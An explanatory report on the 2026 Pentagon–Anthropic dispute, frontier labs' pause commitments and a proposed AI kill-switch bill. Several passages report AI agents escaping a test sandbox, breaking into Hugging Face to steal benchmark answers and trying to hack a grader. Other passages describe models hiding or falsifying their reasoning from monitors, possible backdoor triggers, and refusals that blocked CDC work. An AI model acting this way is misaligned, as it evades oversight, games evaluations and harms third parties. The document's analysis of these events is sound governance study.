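American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Only Claude was part of the Pentagon's classified work, through a partnership with the defence software company Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts raise questions and concerns about Pentagon’s threat to blacklist Anthropic*. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire with no human involvement.

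In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises the emails in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not designed for. Pentagon officials objected that the bans left too many grey areas to be workable, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*.

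Two incidents made officials suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, recalled a meeting on 4 December at which Anthropic said the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a ban. Michael thought Anthropic was claiming the right to approve operations, though it may have meant to offer flexibility. Later an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, which according to press accounts was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object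 to Claude's use in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. If Anthropic did not accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would name it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

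The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order that boycott.

### Two laws and two rulings

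Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March relied on two laws. The older one, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, for instance by planting harmful functions in it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March.

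Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war (the United States was then fighting Iran).

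On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them in public, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. They had justified the designation only with a four-page memo by Michael, although the department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin also cited an email about a new contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, in which he wrote "I think we are very close here".

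A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as merely to arrange or control skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow. On that reading, openly withholding two uses is enough to meet the definition. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deception and sabotage, and that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

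The two rulings are partly compatible because they apply different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But they conflict on why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. The appeals court found that it did so because the company refused a contract term, whereas Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The record contains evidence for both. Hegseth tied his ultimatum to the contract term, but his announcement also attacked the company for "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

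The exclusion under the 2018 act therefore stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

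### What Anthropic could stop

The Pentagon's account of the danger changed as the case went on. In his memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he submitted a second declaration that discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

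Anthropic argued in its opening brief to the D.C. Circuit on 22 April that once the Defense Department deploys Claude, the company no longer has access and has no "kill switch" to use (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*).

The claim is plausible because of how the deployment works. Anthropic hosts its commercial models or sells them through cloud companies, and it can close a customer's account. For classified networks, it supplies a finished model from Claude Gov, its version for national security users, and the Pentagon or a contractor such as Palantir runs it. Before anyone uses the model, the department and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic answers questions about the tests but does not run or supervise them. After testing, the model stays as it was delivered. Anthropic cannot see users' prompts.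 A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

Claude's role also limited the effect a shutdown could have had. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it wasn't connected to anything that could fire a weapon. If Claude had been shut down during an operation, analysts would have lost a fast way to read intelligence, which could still matter a great deal.

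Most of these technical details come from Anthropic's own executives, which is a reason to doubt them. But the government has the machines, said it was auditing them for intrusions, and had every reason to contradict the company if it could. It offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, and Judge Lin treated the company's inability to do so as undisputed. The D.C. Circuit also found no back door, but it ruled against Anthropic because the company shapes each new version through training and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

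Anthropic's control over new versions of Claude gives it real influence over the military. Claude can't be patched like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one after testing. If the company stopped supplying new models, the existing one would keep working but would fall behind, and an adversary with newer AI would gain an advantage over months. This could hurt the military badly in a long war, but it could not stop an operation under way.

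The contract gives Anthropic a legal right to restrict how its model is used, but very little power to enforce the restrictions. The company could refuse to renew, or sue if it learned of a forbidden use, but it has no way to monitor for one. It would need the Pentagon's cooperation or a court order to remove the model from a classified network. The bans probably had more effect on people inside the Pentagon. An officer or military lawyer unsure whether a task counted as "autonomous warfare" might hesitate, even though Anthropic would never know.

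Refusals trained into the model are harder to classify. They take effect automatically during use and can leave an operator unable to proceed. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help resolve the problem. Lucas Hansen of the Civic AI Security Program, a non-profit, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic trains these limits into Claude from the start, so removing them would require a deep change to the model. Still, such a refusal is a fixed property of the product, so the Pentagon can test for it before accepting delivery, and Anthropic cannot activate it during a battle.

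The government later argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model, for instance by training it to fail in circumstances that the tests did not cover. A hidden refusal of this kind, set off by a secret trigger in a model that otherwise behaved normally, would be a true off-switch. Testing might miss it, because testers can only try the situations they think of. This is the Pentagon's strongest technical argument, but it applies to every supplier of a large AI model, as government lawyers conceded when they accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". The government still claimed that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted, but Lin found no evidence that the company had ever tried or planned to interfere with an operation.

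The Pentagon and the contractors running its systems, rather than Anthropic, had an off-switch in the sense that Michael first described, since they could remove the model themselves.

### Suppliers that did have a switch

SpaceX holds such a switch in Ukraine. It operates the Starlink satellites that carry much of the Ukrainian army's communications, so it can decide where the service works. In September 2022 Elon Musk, its chief executive, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. A Reuters investigation in July 2025 found that in the same autumn Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including Kherson, during a counter-offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne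 Shotwell, said it had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones.

This was close to what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. SpaceX had live control over a service that troops were using, and one executive could decide how far it reached. The Pentagon responded more gently to SpaceX than to Anthropic. In June 2023 it signed a contract with SpaceX to provide Starlink to Ukraine, which put the service on firmer terms but left the company in control of the satellites.

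Microsoft acted more slowly. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. After a review, the company announced on 25 September that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, but it continued its other work for the ministry. By then, according to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the data elsewhere.

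Microsoft could turn off the service because it owned the servers, but it learned of the use from journalists and said it had not looked at the customer's content. A supplier can therefore be able to turn off a service without knowing when a customer has broken its rules. On the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic could not turn off its models and did not know whether their use broke its rules. It can turn off models it hosts, as it showed when the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict two of them in June.

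### The military's case and the company's

The Pentagon thinks a supplier should have no further say over an operation that the law permits, because elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military decisions and company executives do not. This argument applies even if the supplier cannot shut its product down remotely. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's statement that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But Thayer objects to a vendor becoming essential to a mission while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what capabilities they have.

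Anthropic answers that its bans concerned broad kinds of use and gave it no role in particular operations. It argues on technical grounds that a developer knows how its models fail, and that it would be irresponsible to sell a model for identifying targets if the developer thinks it will misidentify them. Anthropic also appeals to conscience and law. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, went further and told DefenseScoop that the limits were the bare minimum for the Pentagon to meet its constitutional and international obligations. Anthropic had also stated its conditions openly, the military had worked under them for two years, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier.

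Both sides accept that the department may stop buying from Anthropic. Lin wrote that it is free to choose its AI vendor, and her order does not require it to use Claude. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who had earlier opposed kill switches in AI chips, called cancelling a contract over unwelcome restrictions "standard procurement practice". The serious disagreement is about what else the government may do.

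Anthropic has the better argument here. Ending the contract would have dealt with the bans, and the department never explained why ordinary procurement rules could not also keep Claude out of its contractors' systems. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use. The 2018 act may allow this, but it leaves suppliers in a weak position, because a company that refuses the department's demands could lose its other defence customers too. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

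### Finding other suppliers

The Pentagon had started to reduce its dependence on suppliers before the dispute became public. In August 2025 it published a guide for its contracting officers on acquiring the rights to modify military AI systems with or without the supplier's help, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). Such rights could allow the military to remove refusals trained into a model, which an "all lawful uses" clause cannot do. They would be of little use unless the military also had the model's weights and people able to retrain a frontier model.

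The Pentagon also looked for replacements. By February OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, and officials expected them to accept "all lawful uses" for classified work. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. After a backlash from staff and the public, OpenAI amended the agreement to add limits on surveillance, so the first replacement also came with conditions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, which suggests that objections to military uses could arise at other suppliers.

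Having several suppliers limits the damage if one refuses, but switching between them is slow. In March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. The harder part is getting security approvals, adapting the software built around Claude and changing users' habits. Kahn worried that staff who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would keep looking for those and miss the new model's.

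In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

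## Companies' promises to stop development

Anthropic could not access Claude once the Pentagon was running it, but it can always decide not to train or release its next model. Every frontier developer has this off-switch and can use it before a dangerous model exists, without anyone else's consent. From 2023, the leading companies promised in writing to use it if their safety measures fell behind their models' capabilities. They have since qualified those promises, mostly by making them depend on what competitors do, although OpenAI unilaterally stopped training twice in 2026.

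### The Seoul commitments

At a summit held by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they promised not to develop or deploy AI systems if they could not sufficiently mitigate the risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories.

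Each company was to publish a safety framework with thresholds for the risk it would consider intolerable. It would then test its models, add safeguards where a model came close to a threshold, and stop development if the safeguards could not keep the risk below it. The companies signed before settling the thresholds, which they left for a later summit in France. The text did not specify how to measure a risk or who would check the result, and it set no penalty for breaking the promise. A company could comply by choosing a threshold it never expected to reach.

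*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares detailed policies that three of the signatories had already published: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies have to specify what the Seoul text left open.

### What would trigger a stop now

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had the clearest trigger for a pause. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful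 models" if it scaled faster than it could follow the safety procedures.

In October 2024 Anthropic added an exception to this promise in a footnote. It might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. The company would have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

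Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. In its place were recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and rules for outside review. An appendix covers "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A missing safeguard had been enough to require a pause under the old rule, but now a company in a close second place could keep training without the safeguard and still comply with the policy. By late May Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

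The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, which includes a model that can carry out AI research without people, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

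That last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. But it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful developer's, so if a rival has hardly any safeguards, OpenAI has to do very little to exceed them.

Google DeepMind has never promised to pause in the way that Anthropic did in 2023. In its May 2024 framework, the company said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause development, pause deployment, or take additional precautions. In a February 2025 revision, it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

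### The case for carrying on

Anthropic explained the February change by arguing that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The developer that paused, it said, would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the rest of the industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

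This argument works better for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so a pause by one careful company gives limited protection. But a model that might escape its developer's control is dangerous whatever other companies are doing. If Anthropic could not contain its next model, training it would add to the risk even if OpenAI were more reckless. The companies' clauses on competitors therefore make most sense for misuse, but the February change covered much more than that.

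Critics also object that if every company promises to stop only when its competitors do, they can all keep their promises and carry on. ("How separate switches produce a race" covers whether pausing alone is ever worthwhile.) Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

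The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the most prominent criticism, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised more than $81 billion. The signatories object that Anthropic is competing to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company warns that people could lose control of such systems. They accuse Anthropic of using safety as a brand while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that would suit it, and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), writing for the Center in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

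Anthropic (2026) published its new policy on the day of the February change, with a post defending it, so "quietly" is unfair, at least about that change. The charge that Anthropic is racing to build something it calls dangerous is harder to dismiss. In November its chief executive conceded part of it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that Anthropic has the most influence in improving other companies' practices when it leads, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the company's record justifies the strategy. The signatories do not agree on an alternative. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for arguing that AI development should go faster.

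Amodei still calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says he believes safe AI is possible, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a real condition for stopping and does not mention rivals, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about safe AI more than he argues for it.

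### OpenAI's pauses and the unreleased models

OpenAI has shown that a company can stop development without waiting for its competitors. In July 2026 it halted development after its own AI agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written that September, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

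The second pause came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would start again "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It expected to have to pause again as new problems emerged.

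These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop alone, but they were limited. Both followed an incident, whereas the written policies are meant to take effect before one. OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough, and its released models kept running during both pauses. Between the two, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which was so popular that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A short pause in training is probably easier for a company when its latest product is selling that well.

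By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic faced the question of what to do with models they had already trained. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

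An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied the basic problem. However, the sources are anonymous and the companies have published little about the models concerned, so outsiders can't judge how many employees hold these views or whether they are right.

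Staff also debated restricting future frontier models to internal use. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would not be a full safety stop. As Mills notes, unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic made the same point in its reply: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A promise that applies only at release would therefore not have covered that attack, the worst incident of the year.

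### Could several companies stop together?

A joint pause would address the objection that if one company paused, its rivals would carry on. In early September Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with other developers. Days later Amodei proposed a plan in three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee, to check whether it was keeping its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei said that "pacing" did not mean halting training. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

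Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was about to sell shares.

An antitrust suit followed almost at once. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on the suit, filed by 21 September, which alleges that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can usually share information about security flaws or develop common tests, since each company still decides for itself what to build and sell. An agreement to delay better products is much riskier legally, because it resembles a cartel's agreement to limit output.

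Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had justified by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors may not defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could try to argue that their case is different by showing that a narrow, temporary pause was necessary to fix a specific danger, but they would be taking a considerable risk. Even a public offer to pause if rivals did might look like an invitation to collude. A company may still pause alone, and competitors may jointly ask the government to impose a limit on all of them.

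The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted their sincerity. The administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The charge is only partly convincing, because a voluntary pause by the leaders would let smaller companies catch up, though it would also preserve the leaders' positions relative to each other. Amodei argued for coordinated pacing on the grounds that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to what competition regulators worry about.

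Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse but suggest how companies could hold safety talks in the meantime. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion or whether companies needed special protection. Clear guidance from regulators on what they would tolerate might be enough for a short pause after an incident, but is less likely to be enough for a standing agreement to limit models' capabilities.

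The White House brought together six AI companies, which signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord was not meant to slow development. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

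Any joint limit also needs a measure that every company accepts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that in November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. A limit would presumably forbid companies from going below a certain perplexity for a time. Unlike a cap on computing power, it would still restrain a company that found a more efficient way to train.

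However, much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves at tasks by trial and error, and this can make a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training, and let outsiders check the results for unreleased models. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do the checking, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They would give rivals a reason to believe that a company had paused, but they have no power to make it pause.

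In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Such a law would avoid the antitrust problem because companies would not need to agree with each other to follow it. It would also take the final decision to stop away from the developers.

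## Laws that would let governments order a shutdown

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the US government order a developer to shut down a dangerous model. In June, the government had resorted to export controls because no law clearly let it stop an American model at home. The European Union and China already have narrower powers over AI services, while Britain has refused to create a shutdown power.

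### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and turned off the classifiers that normally block such work. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The test machines had no direct internet access and could install software only through a proxy, an internal server that fetches and stores packages.

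The models used a lot of computing power looking for a way out and found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy. They exploited it, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the benchmark, and used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to take the answers from its live database. OpenAI thinks the models were only trying to solve the benchmark.

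Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the tool that monitors its security. OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services, one to relay traffic and another to store data.

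Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own servers, and had begun to contain the damage before the two companies' security teams made contact. OpenAI's security staff had noticed the activity separately. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. No government had to order any of this. A legal power to order a shutdown would matter more if a company were unwilling to act or did not believe anything was wrong.

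In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, also lists Britain's AI Security Institute among the organisations that disclosed serious containment failures.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Their announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites the Hugging Face break-in and the June order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein had made the same complaint in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the argument that Washington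 has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it.

The bill applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, or a product that incorporates one, offer it to others online, and, counting affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the thresholds could change without a new vote in Congress. Lieu says in an interview published by his office that the current text would not affect open-weight models.

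Each company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version, but it would not have to include them. A hospital that depends on a model, for example, would much rather use last year's version than have none.

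The government could order a shutdown only after a covered incident, which the bill defines as any of the following "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
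- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. The bill does not define "other structured testing".

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry it out, so the government would have no direct means of shutting down the system. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the system did, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress on the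 incident and the order.

A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, but must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company may also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no limit on how long an order can last.

Ordinary violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order carries penalties of up to $20 million a day. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the larger penalty would soon ruin it. The leading developers could afford to defy an order for longer, but the department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

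The bill gives foreign governments no role in this process and does not require the department to notify them. A hospital abroad could receive the notice to users, so it might learn of a shutdown from its supplier before its own government heard from Washington.

H.R. 9917 is not yet law and will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Would it have covered the incidents its sponsors cite?

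The sponsors present the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but the draft on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. That may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly. It excludes structured testing, and the models were taking a test when they broke out.

OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the episode was part of an internal evaluation. The government could answer that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, and that nobody was testing anything on Hugging Face's servers. I think the government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the wording leaves room for doubt that would be better settled before an emergency.

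The other conditions are also in doubt. The break-in killed nobody, and no published estimate puts the damage near $100 million, so the government would probably have to call it a loss of control. But OpenAI had told the models to solve hacking problems, and they were trying to get the solutions. It is debatable whether cheating on an assigned task counts as pursuing an unintended goal. The bill also identifies companies by the revenue they earn from a system they offer to others, and OpenAI never sold the prototype. OpenAI would qualify through its commercial models, but it could dispute whether an order can cover a model it kept to itself.

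H.R. 9917 would not have authorized the June order either. The bill lets the Secretary act only once an incident "has occurred". Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and officials expected criminals to misuse the model, but it had not escaped, hidden anything or caused a disaster.

Congress could fix the testing problem by ending the exclusion as soon as a system gets outside its test environment. Covering the June case is harder because the law would have to let officials stop a model over a predicted harm, and the dispute that month was about whether the prediction was right.

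### Vague triggers and the risk of abuse

Other parts of the bill may be too broad. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified. H.R. 9917 does name the Secretary as the person who gives the order, but it is much less clear about when the Secretary may do so.

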